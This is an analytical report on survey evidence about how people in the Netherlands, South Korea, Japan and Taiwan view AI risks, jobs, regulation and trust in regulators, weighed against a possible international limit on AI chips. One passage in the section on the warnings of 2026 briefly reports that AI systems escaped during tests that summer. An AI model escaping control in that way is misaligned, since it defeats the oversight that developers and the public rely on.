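Greater familiarity with AI would have made South Korea look even less worried. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. If South Koreans had been as familiar with AI as the Japanese, and enthusiasm at each level of familiarity had stayed the same, about 29% of the country would have been mainly excited instead of 22%. This calculation assumes that hearing about AI makes people excited, but it may be that excited people read more about it.

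The 21% figure is also a doubtful measure of what South Koreans know. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the country had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other except the United States. South Korean respondents may take "a lot" to mean more than Japanese respondents do.

Familiarity with AI may still help explain how excitement and pessimism can go together. Internationally, people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs. In many countries, they are also more likely to be mainly excited about it. Someone who has watched AI do an hour's office work in a minute could easily be both impressed and worried for office workers.

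#### National gain and personal loss

Another possible explanation is that South Koreans see AI as good for the country but bad for themselves. The AI boom has greatly helped exports, and a person could welcome that while fearing for their own job.

Pew's results don't fit this explanation well. South Koreans expressed little worry when asked about daily life, which is personal, but a lot when asked about national issues such as jobs in the country and the gap between rich and poor. If anything, they seem comfortable with AI in their own lives and pessimistic about what it will do to everyone else.

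People in other countries make the same distinction. In a December 2022 Pew survey of Americans, 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Gallup's 2026 results show a weaker version of the pattern. In 25 countries, a majority of those who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but a majority expected it to be good for their country in only 18, according to Chalfant.

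The International Social Survey Programme asked the same people about AI they might use and about AI that might replace workers. Bautista and colleagues found that South Koreans and Japanese were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery. They do not mention either country as unusually calm about AI replacing workers. South Koreans' ease with AI therefore seems to extend to using it but not to what employers might do with it.

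That survey also asked people how worried they were about jobs, not what they expected to happen. In the United States the two questions gave similar results in 2024, when about 68% were worried and 64% told Pew there would be fewer jobs. If as many South Koreans were worried about jobs as expect there to be fewer, South Korea would have been close to the top of the 29 countries. Bautista and colleagues name Greece and the Philippines near the top, but not South Korea. This is some evidence that more South Koreans expect fewer jobs than are worried about jobs, though that survey's interviews in South Korea may have taken place well before Pew's.

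The success of Samsung and SK Hynix may make some people feel better about AI, though none of these surveys measured this. In September 2025, for example, SK Hynix agreed to pay its employees a tenth of its operating profit in bonuses. But most South Koreans work for neither company, and gains that go to the staff of a few exporters are consistent with the expectation that the gap between rich and poor will widen.

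The wording of the questions probably explains most of the puzzle, and much of the rest is probably that people feel differently about using AI than about losing work to it. Many South Koreans would agree with a politician who warned about jobs and inequality, but far fewer would agree with one who attacked AI itself. A limit on AI chips would be easier to defend as protection for workers than as a way to have less AI.

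### Taiwan and the question about jobs

The International Social Survey Programme asked people in all four places how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs in the next ten years. On average, about 60% of adults in the 29 countries were very or somewhat worried. The share was roughly 43% in Finland, near the bottom, and 82% in the Philippines, at the top. Bautista and colleagues also place Lithuania near the bottom and Greece near the top. They don't list any of the four chip-making countries at either end, so all four probably fall in between, where many countries have similar shares. They warn against ranking those countries by small differences.

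Worry about jobs is therefore common in Taiwan as well. Even if Taiwan's result were as low as Finland's, more than four in ten Taiwanese adults would be worried, and if it were near the average, a clear majority would be. Nothing in the survey suggests that Taiwan is much calmer or much more anxious than the other three countries. But it is not known whether Taiwanese people combine this worry with excitement, as South Koreans do, or are cool towards AI, as the Dutch are. No cross-national poll supports the assumption that Taiwanese opinion resembles South Korean opinion because both make chips.

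### How much nationality explains

Phrases such as "the Koreans are excited about AI" describe averages, and people within each country differ a great deal. Bautista and colleagues estimated that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in answers, depending on the question. The rest is variation among people in the same country.

They used a statistic called the intraclass correlation. For a question with two outcomes, such as worried or not, the usual formula is

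σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

Here σ² is the variance between countries, measured in log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of worried to unworried people). The other term, π²/3 or about 3.29, is the model's individual-level variance.

A result of 5 to 7% still leaves real differences between countries, because it corresponds to a standard deviation (σ) of between 0.42 and 0.50. If 60% of people are worried in the typical country, around two-thirds of countries should fall within one standard deviation of it, or between about 50% and 70%. Taiwan has no published figure on worry about jobs, so that range is also a reasonable guess for Taiwan.

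If 50% of people are worried in one country and 70% in another, and a pollster picks one person at random from each, the two will give the same answer half the time. In 35% of pairs only the person from the more worried country will be worried, and in 15% only the person from the less worried country will be. Knowing someone's nationality therefore does not help much in guessing their opinion. But the 20-point difference matters a great deal to a government, because it separates an evenly divided public from a large majority.

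Pew's question on general concern gives a similar result. In 2025 the share of people who were mainly concerned averaged 35% across the 25 countries, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points. Differences of that size between countries account for about 4% of all the variation in whether a person is mainly concerned. This calculation is simpler than the one Bautista and colleagues made, but it shows that their finding isn't limited to questions about jobs and robots.

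Some of the variation within countries is noise, since the same person might answer differently on another day. But much of it is real, and it can be larger than the differences between countries. Poushter and colleagues found that 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, against 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is wider than the 34-point gap between South Korea and the United States. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned, a gap of 15 points, compared with only six points between the Dutch and the Japanese.

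In about half the countries Pew surveyed, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, and in many countries so were people who spent less time online. Such differences matter for an AI chip limit because some groups vote more than others, which polls of all adults don't reflect. In Japan's 2021 general election, about 71% of people in their sixties voted, compared with only about 37% of people in their twenties. If concern about AI is now growing mainly among young Japanese, politicians have less reason to respond to it than if it were growing among older people.

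## Whether people fear catastrophe or jobs, fraud and lost privacy

Limits on AI chips are mainly meant to prevent a catastrophe, but the most common fears in surveys are more ordinary. Dutch people worry about fake information and privacy, and Taiwanese internet users worry about their personal data. Most people in the Netherlands and South Korea expect AI to destroy jobs. Relatively few people mention AI when pollsters ask what could end humanity, but many more agree that it could when pollsters suggest it.

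### Two ways of asking about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory asks an open question, in which respondents have to come up with three events that could cause human extinction. The group counts "robots" and "computers" as mentions of AI, but not "technology". A prompted question names AI, either in a list of possible causes or on its own.

Pollsters have tried both kinds of question in Britain. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults an open question between 31 July and 2 August 2024. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and weighted the answers to match the population. A year earlier, the pollster YouGov had asked Britons to pick up to three causes from a list.

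| Possible cause of extinction | Named in answer to the open question, 2024 | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

AI's share was almost twice as high when people chose from a list, while climate change's was a third lower. That drop is partly because people chose only about two answers on average from YouGov's list, while nearly everyone gave three to the open question. This difference lowered every figure in the right-hand column, but AI still scored higher. So did nuclear war, but Elsey and Moss counted people who wrote only "war" separately, which lowered the nuclear figure in their own survey.

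They suggest two explanations for the AI result and call both speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly, and a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. The open question also allows only three answers, so someone who thinks AI is the fourth most likely cause counts the same as someone who has never heard of the idea.

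Surveys that ask about AI alone produce even higher figures, because respondents don't have to weigh it against anything else. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the research group where Elsey and Moss work, the median respondent saw a 15% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll from September 2026 in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity, though people can agree with that if they merely think it possible.

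Answers to an open question better show what is already on people's minds, while answers to a prompted question are a better guide to what people might say after a public debate. A government that proposed a limit on AI chips would have to explain why, and its explanation would act as a prompt. The prompted figures therefore help in judging whether a government could persuade the public, but they exaggerate how much pressure it is under now.

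### The Netherlands

The only open figure for any of the four countries is an old Dutch one. In a study published in 2023, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory tested news articles and videos about the risk of extinction from AI on 500 American and Dutch adults recruited through Prolific. Elsey and Moss report that about 11% of the Dutch respondents and 7% of the Americans named AI as a likely cause of extinction. Even if half of the 500 were Dutch, their figure would have a margin of error of about four points, so the Dutch may not have been more aware of the risk than the Americans. Prolific's users also tend to be more educated than the public, and Georgiadis did not weight for this.

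The same study shows how much the form of the question matters. Before seeing any article or video, participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at 13.5% on average, yet most of them had not put AI on their own lists.

After the article or video, the average estimate rose to 20.3%, and about 40% of participants moved AI up their list or added it. This suggests that many people who don't mention the danger have no firm view against it. But Georgiadis had no comparison group that saw something unrelated, and participants answered the same questions twice in one sitting. Some may have given the answer they thought she wanted.

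A more recent Dutch survey comes close to asking about loss of control. The consulting firm KPMG, which sells advice on the responsible use of AI, and the polling firm Ipsos I&O surveyed 1,013 people aged 18 to 75 in October 2025. According to KPMG's *Nationale onderzoek AI vertrouwensmonitor 2025* (2025), 33% agreed that people will always keep sufficient control over AI systems, 35% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Doubt about human control is therefore common in the Netherlands, but the question doesn't mention disaster, and someone might disagree because they expect an algorithm to cut off benefits unfairly.

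KPMG also asked about six specific worries:

| Worry | Share of respondents worried |
|---|---|
| Fake information made by AI | 89% |
| Privacy and personal data | 85% |
| AI in warfare | 83% |
| Humans no longer being involved | 81% |
| Copyright | 72% |
| Energy use and the environment | 69% |

At least two-thirds of respondents were worried about each of the six items, and they could say yes to all of them, so we can learn little about their priorities from their answers. The same people were positive about AI on balance, with 41% seeing it more as an opportunity and 29% more as a threat on a five-point scale. KPMG left out the 11% of people who did not know the term "AI", a group that included about a third of those aged 65 to 75.

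KPMG's list did not include jobs, but Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, asked about them in its 2025 Perceptions survey. *Almost half of workers believe AI could do their job* (2026) reports that 75% of adults expected AI to lead to the loss of certain jobs, 2% did not, and most of the others said "maybe". It also reports that 64% expected workers to lose knowledge and skills, while 57% expected higher productivity and 46% expected AI to ease labour shortages.

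Almost everyone expects job losses, but most of these people did not seem to fear for their own jobs. Among those in paid work, 41% thought AI could do part of their job and 4% thought it could do all of it. Statistics Netherlands asked only these two groups whether they were concerned, and 48% were, including 8% who were very concerned. So about one in five Dutch workers thinks AI could do at least part of their job and is worried about it, and about one in 28 is very worried.

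This makes it harder to defend a limit on AI chips in the Netherlands as protection for workers. Companies need accelerators to run AI at scale as well as to develop it, so fewer chips would slow the automation of office work. But most Dutch people expect that automation to affect others rather than themselves, and most want the productivity that a limit would sacrifice.

### Taiwan

Three recent publications on Taiwanese surveys cover privacy, false information, and whether AI does more good than harm. None of them reports a question about extinction or loss of control.

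The most general result comes from the National Development Council, the government's planning agency. *The Public's Perceptions and Usage of AI in Taiwan* (Huang, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 1,171 people between 19 and 27 May 2025. Interviewers said that some people believe AI can benefit society and others think it poses many risks, then asked whether the benefits or the risks were greater. Of those surveyed, 57% said the benefits, 21% said the risks and 22% thought them equal.

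These percentages leave out about one respondent in ten who gave no answer. Including them, 51% of the sample saw more benefits and 19% more risks. The introduction to the questions probably also made answers more favorable to AI. Interviewers described AI as technology that assists with everyday tasks and mentioned chatbots, voice recognition and ChatGPT, so respondents would naturally judge it as a convenience. About a fifth still saw more risk than benefit, which suggests some real unease. 55% of the sample had never used AI.

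The *2025 Taiwan Internet Report* from TWNIC, which manages Taiwan's internet domain names, surveyed 2,142 adults by landline and mobile phone between 28 July and 1 September 2025. It asked the internet users among them how much misinformation and leaks of private data from generative AI affected them and other people. Interviewers told some respondents that AI "will" cause the harm and others that it "may".

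| Harm | Large risk to me ("will" / "may") | Large risk to others ("will" / "may") |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or misinformation | 20% / 17% | 62% / 61% |
| Leaks of private data | 37% / 39% | 60% / 62% |

TWNIC concludes that people worry more about privacy than about misinformation, but this is true only of the risk to themselves. They thought other people were about equally exposed to both. Many seem confident that they can spot a false story, but being sceptical can't stop a company from losing their data. TWNIC also draws lessons from the effect of "will" and "may", but the gaps are only about three points, which could be chance with samples of this size.

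Older evidence suggests that the worry about personal data predates ChatGPT. *Does Occupation Affect Views on AI?* (Taiwan Empirical Survey Data Platform, 2025) describes sociologist Fan Gang-Hua's analysis of the Taiwan Social Change Survey, which is run by Academia Sinica, the national academy. Nearly 65% of respondents thought AI development benefited society. Fan sorted respondents into four types. The first type, which included most professionals, technicians and clerical workers, both valued AI and worried about its effects on society. The second worried mainly about crimes involving personal data, the third feared that people would use AI violently, and the fourth was relaxed about AI.

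Fear of violence was the closest of these to catastrophic risk. Skilled tradespeople stood out for it, but only 14% of them belonged to this type. The data come from 2019, the fifth year of the survey's seventh round, before most Taiwanese people could have used a chatbot, so they can't show whether the fear of violence has grown since.

Taiwan may be the hardest of the four places to argue for limits on AI chips by citing the risk of human extinction. Its people already live with a threat from China to their country's existence. Voters who think chips help prevent an invasion would have to weigh that danger against the more speculative one from AI, and none of these surveys asked people to compare the two.

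### South Korea and Japan

The evidence on specific fears is more indirect for South Korea and Japan. The 28% of Japanese who told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI could have been thinking of fraud, their pensions or a catastrophe caused by AI.

In a 2026 Pew survey, 76% of South Koreans said AI would reduce the number of jobs in their country. Their politics also shows how strongly they can react to a harm with identifiable victims. In August 2024, news spread that users of the messaging service Telegram were making and sharing sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls, students and teachers. About a month later, the National Assembly made it a crime even to possess or watch such images, punishable by up to three years in prison. Politicians clearly thought that delay would be unpopular, though the speed of the law is not a measure of public opinion.

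In Japan, some of the most visible complaints about AI are that it copies people's work. In October 2024, a group of well-known voice actors began a campaign against the use of their voices without permission. A year later, the government asked OpenAI not to infringe the copyright of anime and manga with its video generator, Sora 2. These complaints came from an industry and government ministers, so they are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

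An AI chip limit would do little about either problem, because people can already make deepfakes and imitate voices with small models that run on an ordinary gaming computer. Supporters of a limit would need to persuade South Korean and Japanese voters to care about a danger quite different from the ones their governments have acted on so far.

### Which fears move people to act

People can fear something without wanting to act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues tried to measure the difference on 20 and 21 October 2025 by having 1,063 US residents from online panels judge which of 18 messages would do most to get them to act, for instance by signing a petition or writing to a politician. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

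The method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so a typical message came up about 3,500 times in all. The simplest way to score a message is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

The score runs from −1 to +1. Unlike KPMG's list of worries, this method doesn't let anybody say that everything matters.

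Jobs ranked first of the six themes, and children also ranked high. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The ranking is good evidence that extinction moves Americans less than jobs do, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to extinction. Each set produces one winner and one loser, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Some theme has to finish below zero even if all 18 messages are persuasive. The test also measured willingness to campaign, but a government could agree to a limit that most voters merely tolerated.

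The results for weapons are more encouraging for supporters of a limit. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, ahead of existential risk, even though both describe mass death, perhaps because people have seen what weapons can do. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people struggle to engage with a danger that has no link to their own experience, and note that nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before campaigners asked the public to fear them. They add that world events may have raised the scores for weapons that month. Still, a government might do better to talk about AI helping someone build a biological weapon than about machines taking over.

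Jobs were the winning theme, but people in focus groups rarely saw them as a political matter. They cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the four chip-making countries. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs in the United States made the messages about jobs more powerful. Those messages might be less effective in Japan, which is short of workers, and in the Netherlands, where nearly half of adults hope AI will help with worker shortages. They would probably work better in South Korea, where so many people expect job losses. The reaction there to deepfakes of schoolgirls suggests that messages about children would also work well.

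Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, in which some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others read about present problems such as discrimination. People were more worried about the present problems, and reading about catastrophe did not make them less so. A politician could therefore warn about extinction without losing the voters who care about fraud, though these experiments do not show that the warning would persuade anyone to support a limit.

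### After the warnings of 2026

AI systems escaped during tests in the summer of 2026, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September. These events were more likely than most to make catastrophe a mainstream fear.

The warnings reached the Dutch. *Verliezen we de controle over AI?* (2026), from EenVandaag, a daily current affairs programme on public television, reported on 11 September that Coxon's colleagues saw more than a 10% chance of AI being able to wipe out humanity within ten years. It described the reaction as unrest and quoted the AI expert Jarno Duursma as saying that even he found it unnerving.

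Others were sceptical. NPO Radio 1's *'Onevenredig' veel aandacht voor doemscenario's AI?* describes a phone-in the same month. One guest, the AI expert Laurens Vreekamp, thought AI bosses' predictions were getting disproportionate attention. Another, the digital strategist Ilyaz Nasrullah, called the companies' alarm a clever way to shift responsibility onto governments. One of the two listeners quoted compared the warnings to the doom stories told about the early internet, and the other thought the discussion too negative. A few guests and listeners can't represent the country, but their reactions show that industry warnings can make people suspicious of the industry rather than afraid of the technology.

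A month later, the same television programme surveyed its own panel. EenVandaag's *4 op 10 met kantoorbaan denken dat AI hun baan zal innemen* (2026), published on 16 October, reports that seven in ten of the more than 22,000 respondents were worried about the rise of AI. Panel members signed up to give their opinions to a current affairs programme, so the true national figure could differ by several points.

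Their reasons differed from the harms in the earlier Dutch surveys. They worried mainly about how fast AI is rising, how it keeps getting smarter and how much power this gives AI companies. They also mentioned information that is hard to check and countries' use of AI as a weapon. Their own jobs seem to have mattered less. People with office jobs were much more likely than those in practical jobs to think AI would take over at least part of their work (42% compared with 15%), but only slightly more likely to be worried about AI (70% compared with 65%).

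Of all the evidence on the four countries, this comes closest to showing a public mood that fits a limit on AI chips, since a limit would directly slow AI's rise. But a limit might not reduce the power of AI companies, because those that already own many accelerators would control a scarce resource. A Dutch opponent of a limit could make this argument.

The EenVandaag result doesn't show that the warnings changed anyone's mind. EenVandaag gives no earlier figure for worry, and seven in ten is not obviously high for the Netherlands. In early 2025, 82% of Dutch adults told Pew that they were at least as concerned about AI as excited. The two questions differ too much to conclude that worry fell, but the figures give no sign that it rose. The share of panel members using an AI tool every day had also doubled in the nine months before the October survey, so people's own experience with AI was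 changing at the same time as the news.

The polls described here also cannot show whether, or how much, opinion has shifted since mid-2026 in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. Pew and Ipsos had finished their 2026 interviews in Japan and South Korea by the middle of May, and the Taiwanese surveys date from 2025 or earlier.

Opinion appears to be shifting elsewhere. In the United States, the share of people who named AI in answer to the Existential Risk Observatory's open question rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the summer of 2026. The last 10-point increase is larger than the margin of error of about seven points for comparing two samples of 300. It also came before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't explain it. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the September warnings.

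Concern about extinction from AI isn't confined to English-speaking countries. *Egy friss felmérés szerint a magyarok valós veszélynek tartják* (Molnár, 2026) reports an October poll in which Hungarians considered it a real danger and a majority would support halting AI development. A single poll can't show whether they thought so before the summer, and Hungary makes little of what a chip limit would restrict. Still, the poll is a reason not to assume that people in smaller countries see the subject as an American preoccupation.

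If the events of 2026 frightened people in the four countries, some of the effect may already have faded. Georgiadis did not question her participants again, but she cites earlier research in which about half of the measured effects of such messages lasted.

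## Whether people want AI regulated and whom they trust to do it

More than four in five internet users in Taiwan want the law to regulate generative AI, and most people in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also want some regulation. But the questions have mainly been about how people and companies use AI, and nobody in the four places was asked about a limit on AI chips in the surveys covered here. Such a limit would probably need both the United States and China to sign it, and most Dutch, South Korean and Japanese people do not trust China to regulate AI effectively.

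### Support for rules

In 2024, over 73% of Taiwanese favoured rules for AI, according to TWNIC. In its summer 2025 survey, 83% supported regulating generative AI by law, including 45% who supported it strongly. The 2025 survey covered 1,891 internet users, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise of nearly ten points. Opposition fell by about as much, which suggests that opponents of regulation changed their minds. Support was above 80% among both men and women and in most age and education groups.

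TWNIC did not survey the roughly 11% of Taiwanese adults who do not use the internet. Even if they all opposed regulation, about 73% of all adults would still support it.

Some of this support may not be strongly held. In the same sample, 83% also agreed that people who use generative AI should take training or courses in it, though this would inconvenience many of them. TWNIC suggests that regulation should tackle deepfakes, fake news and the replacement of jobs. A Taiwanese voter could want all of that and still oppose limits on how many chips TSMC makes.

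For the other three countries, the most comparable question comes from an older survey, which the University of Queensland and KPMG ran in late 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. It used online panels to reach more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands but not Taiwan. Overall, 71% thought AI needed regulation, and this was the majority view everywhere except India. The expert panel that prepared Japan's 2025 AI law cited the Japanese results, in which roughly three in four people thought AI needed regulation and only about one in eight thought existing laws made it safe to use. The law contains no penalties, so the government evidently did not feel forced by public opinion to make it strict.

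More recent survey questions are narrower. Sacchi and Buzzelli's spring 2024 survey found that most South Koreans supported an independent authority to oversee generative AI. In a European Commission survey the same spring, 84% of people across the EU said AI needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency at work.

The results differ when people have to choose between regulation and something else they want. A survey by Ipsos and Google, reproduced by Stanford HAI, asked whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect industries through regulation. South Koreans chose advances by 70% to 30% and the Japanese by 67% to 33%, compared with 58% to 41% across all 21 countries. The survey did not cover Taiwan or the Netherlands.

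The wording of that question favored innovation. It set cures and discoveries against the protection of industries and did not mention protecting people, so someone who wanted a law against deepfakes could easily have chosen innovation. But an opponent of a limit on AI chips would frame the choice in much the same way, by saying that fewer chips would mean slower medical research. In Japan and South Korea, about two-thirds of the public would already be inclined to agree.

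### Rules on use, safety tests, pauses and limits on hardware

"Regulation" can mean anything from labels on videos to an international treaty. Most of the evidence on public opinion concerns rules on how AI is used, such as disclosure, privacy protection and liability for harm. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, 79% of respondents said products and services that use AI should have to disclose it. Stanford HAI reports that this view was shared across all 30 countries surveyed, which included Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands but not Taiwan. Such rules apply to companies that sell or use AI, many of them foreign, and would have almost no effect on sales of memory chips or lithography machines.

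Safety tests for models go a step further. The EU's AI Act, which applies in the Netherlands, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also places safety duties on developers of very large models. Under both laws, whether a developer has to comply depends on how much computation went into training its model, but neither law restricts how many chips a developer may buy or a factory may make. A government could strengthen these tests without asking its chip industry to give up anything, at least until a model failed one.

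Citizen assemblies in Taiwan, in which ordinary people discuss a subject with experts before giving their opinions, have considered some questions about AI rules and tests. One in 2022 dealt with responsible AI innovation. *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes another, held online on 23 March 2024. Invitations went to 200,000 randomly chosen phones, and 447 people attended, nearly nine in ten of whom had at least a college degree. They discussed how large online platforms should use AI against false information, and how far the government should supervise them. Afterwards, 88% wanted a government-backed evaluation centre to test whether language models met standards for accurate information, and 84% wanted the government to suspend AI systems that broke such standards until they were fixed. The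 questions did not cover extinction, a general pause in AI development or chips.

The assembly also showed how quickly support can fall when people hear opposing arguments. The share who thought platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data fell from 83% before the discussion to 56% afterwards. Support for suspending faulty systems fell much less, from 90% to 84%. Some of the change may have had other causes, because the ministry reports no comparison group that answered twice without taking part. Still, 27 points is a large drop in one afternoon for a rule that would have placed no direct burden on the participants.

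A pause or ban on the most advanced AI is closer to the purpose of an AI chip limit. The polls that found majorities for halting or slowing AI come from Hungary, Britain and the United States, and none of the surveys covered here included such a question in Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands or Taiwan.

In the US, a pause on AI research has had less support than regulation. In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities survey of about 2,400 American adults, about 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while about half supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and a quarter opposed it. If support dropped by a similar amount in Taiwan, a majority there would still favor a pause. But the American survey is more than three years old, and Americans have their own reasons to like or dislike a pause, since most of the leading AI companies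 are in the US.

Hardware limits are the only one of the four measures on which these surveys provide no direct evidence. This is a serious gap, because people's opinions on the other measures do not settle what they would think of this one. Someone could consistently want labels on deepfakes but oppose a chip limit, or find labels pointless but support a limit out of fear that companies will build something nobody can control. The 83% in Taiwan therefore does not show whether people there would support or oppose a chip limit.

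A pollster could fill much of the gap with one question about whether people would support or oppose an international agreement to hold AI chip production at its present level, provided that the United States and China also signed. The pollster could ask a random half of the sample about a deep cut instead of a freeze.

### Whom people trust

Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) gives the fullest figures on whom people trust to regulate AI. Interviewers asked people by telephone how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Each cell below gives the percentages who trusted the country or body (a lot or some), distrusted it (not too much or none) and were not sure.

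| Trusted to regulate AI | Netherlands | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 68 / 21 / 11 | 55 / 29 / 15 | 41 / 39 / 21 | not surveyed |
| European Union | 68 / 23 / 9 | 53 / 24 / 24 | 43 / 21 / 37 | not surveyed |
| United States | 35 / 56 / 9 | 58 / 26 / 16 | 41 / 32 / 27 | not surveyed |
| China | 25 / 65 / 10 | 21 / 62 / 17 | 7 / 73 / 20 | not surveyed |

Japan's 7% trust in China is the lowest of the 25 countries surveyed, and the share with a lot of trust rounds to zero. At most 7% of Japanese adults can therefore have trusted both the United States and China, compared with at most 21% in South Korea and 25% in the Netherlands.

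Most Dutch people don't trust the United States to regulate AI, and 30% don't trust it at all. But South Koreans trust it about as much as they trust their own country, and are more likely to trust it than Americans are (44%). The EU is the only one of the three outside powers that more people trust than distrust in all three countries.

Trust among Japanese respondents looks low partly because so many were unsure. Among those who gave a definite answer, about two-thirds trusted the EU to regulate AI, close to the 69% in South Korea. But only half trusted Japan itself, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the low trust in their own government.

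Ipsos asked a similar question online in March and April 2025, as reported by Stanford HAI. In the Netherlands, 48% of respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 46% in South Korea and 32% in Japan. The average across the 30 countries was 54%, and only the United States, at 31%, was below Japan. All three figures are lower than Pew's for trust in people's own country, the Dutch one by 20 points.

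The wording may explain much of this. Pew asked about the country, which could make people think of courts, regulators and civil servants, while Ipsos asked about the government, which many people identify with the politicians in power. The difference matters in the Netherlands because people would be trusting a politician to sign a limit and officials to enforce it. Trust was rather weak even in Pew's higher figures, with only 20% of the Dutch, 11% of South Koreans and 7% of Japanese saying they had a lot of trust in their own country to regulate AI.

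Trust also varies within each country. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that 85% of Dutch people on the left trust the EU to regulate AI, compared with 61% on the right. Supporters of the right-wing populist Party for Freedom are more likely than other Dutch people to trust the United States to do so. A limit on AI chips negotiated through the EU would therefore start with goodwill on the left, while one proposed by the United States might be received more warmly by the voters who like the EU least.

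In most countries, people who are mainly excited about AI trust regulators more than people who are mainly concerned do. In Greece, for example, 62% of excited people trusted the EU to regulate AI, but only 30% of concerned people did. If the same is true in the four chip-making countries, the voters with the strongest reason to want a limit may also be the least confident that anyone would enforce it.

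#### Taiwan

There are no comparable figures for Taiwan. In the TWNIC report for 2024, more than half of Taiwanese supported government oversight of AI, but people aged 18 to 29 were split between the government, companies regulating themselves and users taking responsibility. At the 2024 assembly, participants' trust in the digital ministry rose nine points to 68%, though they may have answered out of politeness because the ministry had commissioned the event.

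Taiwanese trust in foreign powers on AI can only be inferred from more general survey questions. In September 2023, a survey by scholars at Academia Sinica found that about a third of Taiwanese considered the United States trustworthy, and about a tenth said the same of China. Voters who think the United States might abandon them in a war are unlikely to trust it on an agreement about chips, especially if they regard the chips as part of their defence.

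#### Changes since 2025

People's trust in a country to regulate AI partly reflects their general opinion of that country. Pew Research Center found that in Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Trust can therefore change because of an election or a trade war, even if AI policy has not.

Views of the United States have worsened since President Trump returned to office. By spring 2026, people in many countries saw China more positively than the United States, and more had confidence in Xi Jinping than in Trump, according to Schulman and colleagues. This does not necessarily make China a more acceptable partner. A September 2026 survey found that trust in both countries' leadership had fallen (Ruberry, 2026, *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*).

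Pew's 2026 results on AI show the same pattern in poorer countries. Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, 35% the United States and 34% the EU, according to The News International. Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, linked this to China's growing popularity in such countries. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from Chinese state television, presents the survey as a win for China and says it covered 12 countries and regions. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are high-income countries, so the median excludes them and is not evidence that their voters have also grown more favourable to China as a regulator.

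### Whether distrust would sink an agreement

A country that limits AI chips gives something up as soon as the limit takes effect, but the benefit depends on what other countries do. If South Korea cut its output of high-bandwidth memory and China secretly expanded its own, South Koreans would have made a sacrifice and gained nothing. An opposition party could therefore accept that the danger from AI was serious and still oppose the limit by saying that Beijing would cheat.

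A simple calculation shows how strong this objection could be. Suppose a limit costs a country *C* and brings a benefit *B* if China complies, but no benefit if China cheats. A voter who puts the chance of compliance at *p* should accept the limit only if

*p* × *B* > *C*

At a 25% chance of compliance, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost. The Pew percentages show how many people trust China to regulate the use of AI effectively, not how likely each person thinks it is to cheat, so they aren't values of *p*. A government can also be strict with its own companies and still break a treaty. But a voter who doesn't trust China to regulate AI probably has little confidence that it would keep a treaty.

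Supporters of a limit can reply that distrust justifies demanding verification rather than refusing a deal, because inspections can make an agreement worthwhile even for someone who expects cheating. Suppose inspectors would expose cheating after the country had borne a tenth of the cost, and the country could then leave. With the same 25% chance of compliance, the expected cost falls to about a third of *C*, so the benefit has to be only 1.3 times the full cost. This argument works best for a freeze, because a country that had closed plants and lost their engineers could not quickly recover by leaving the agreement.

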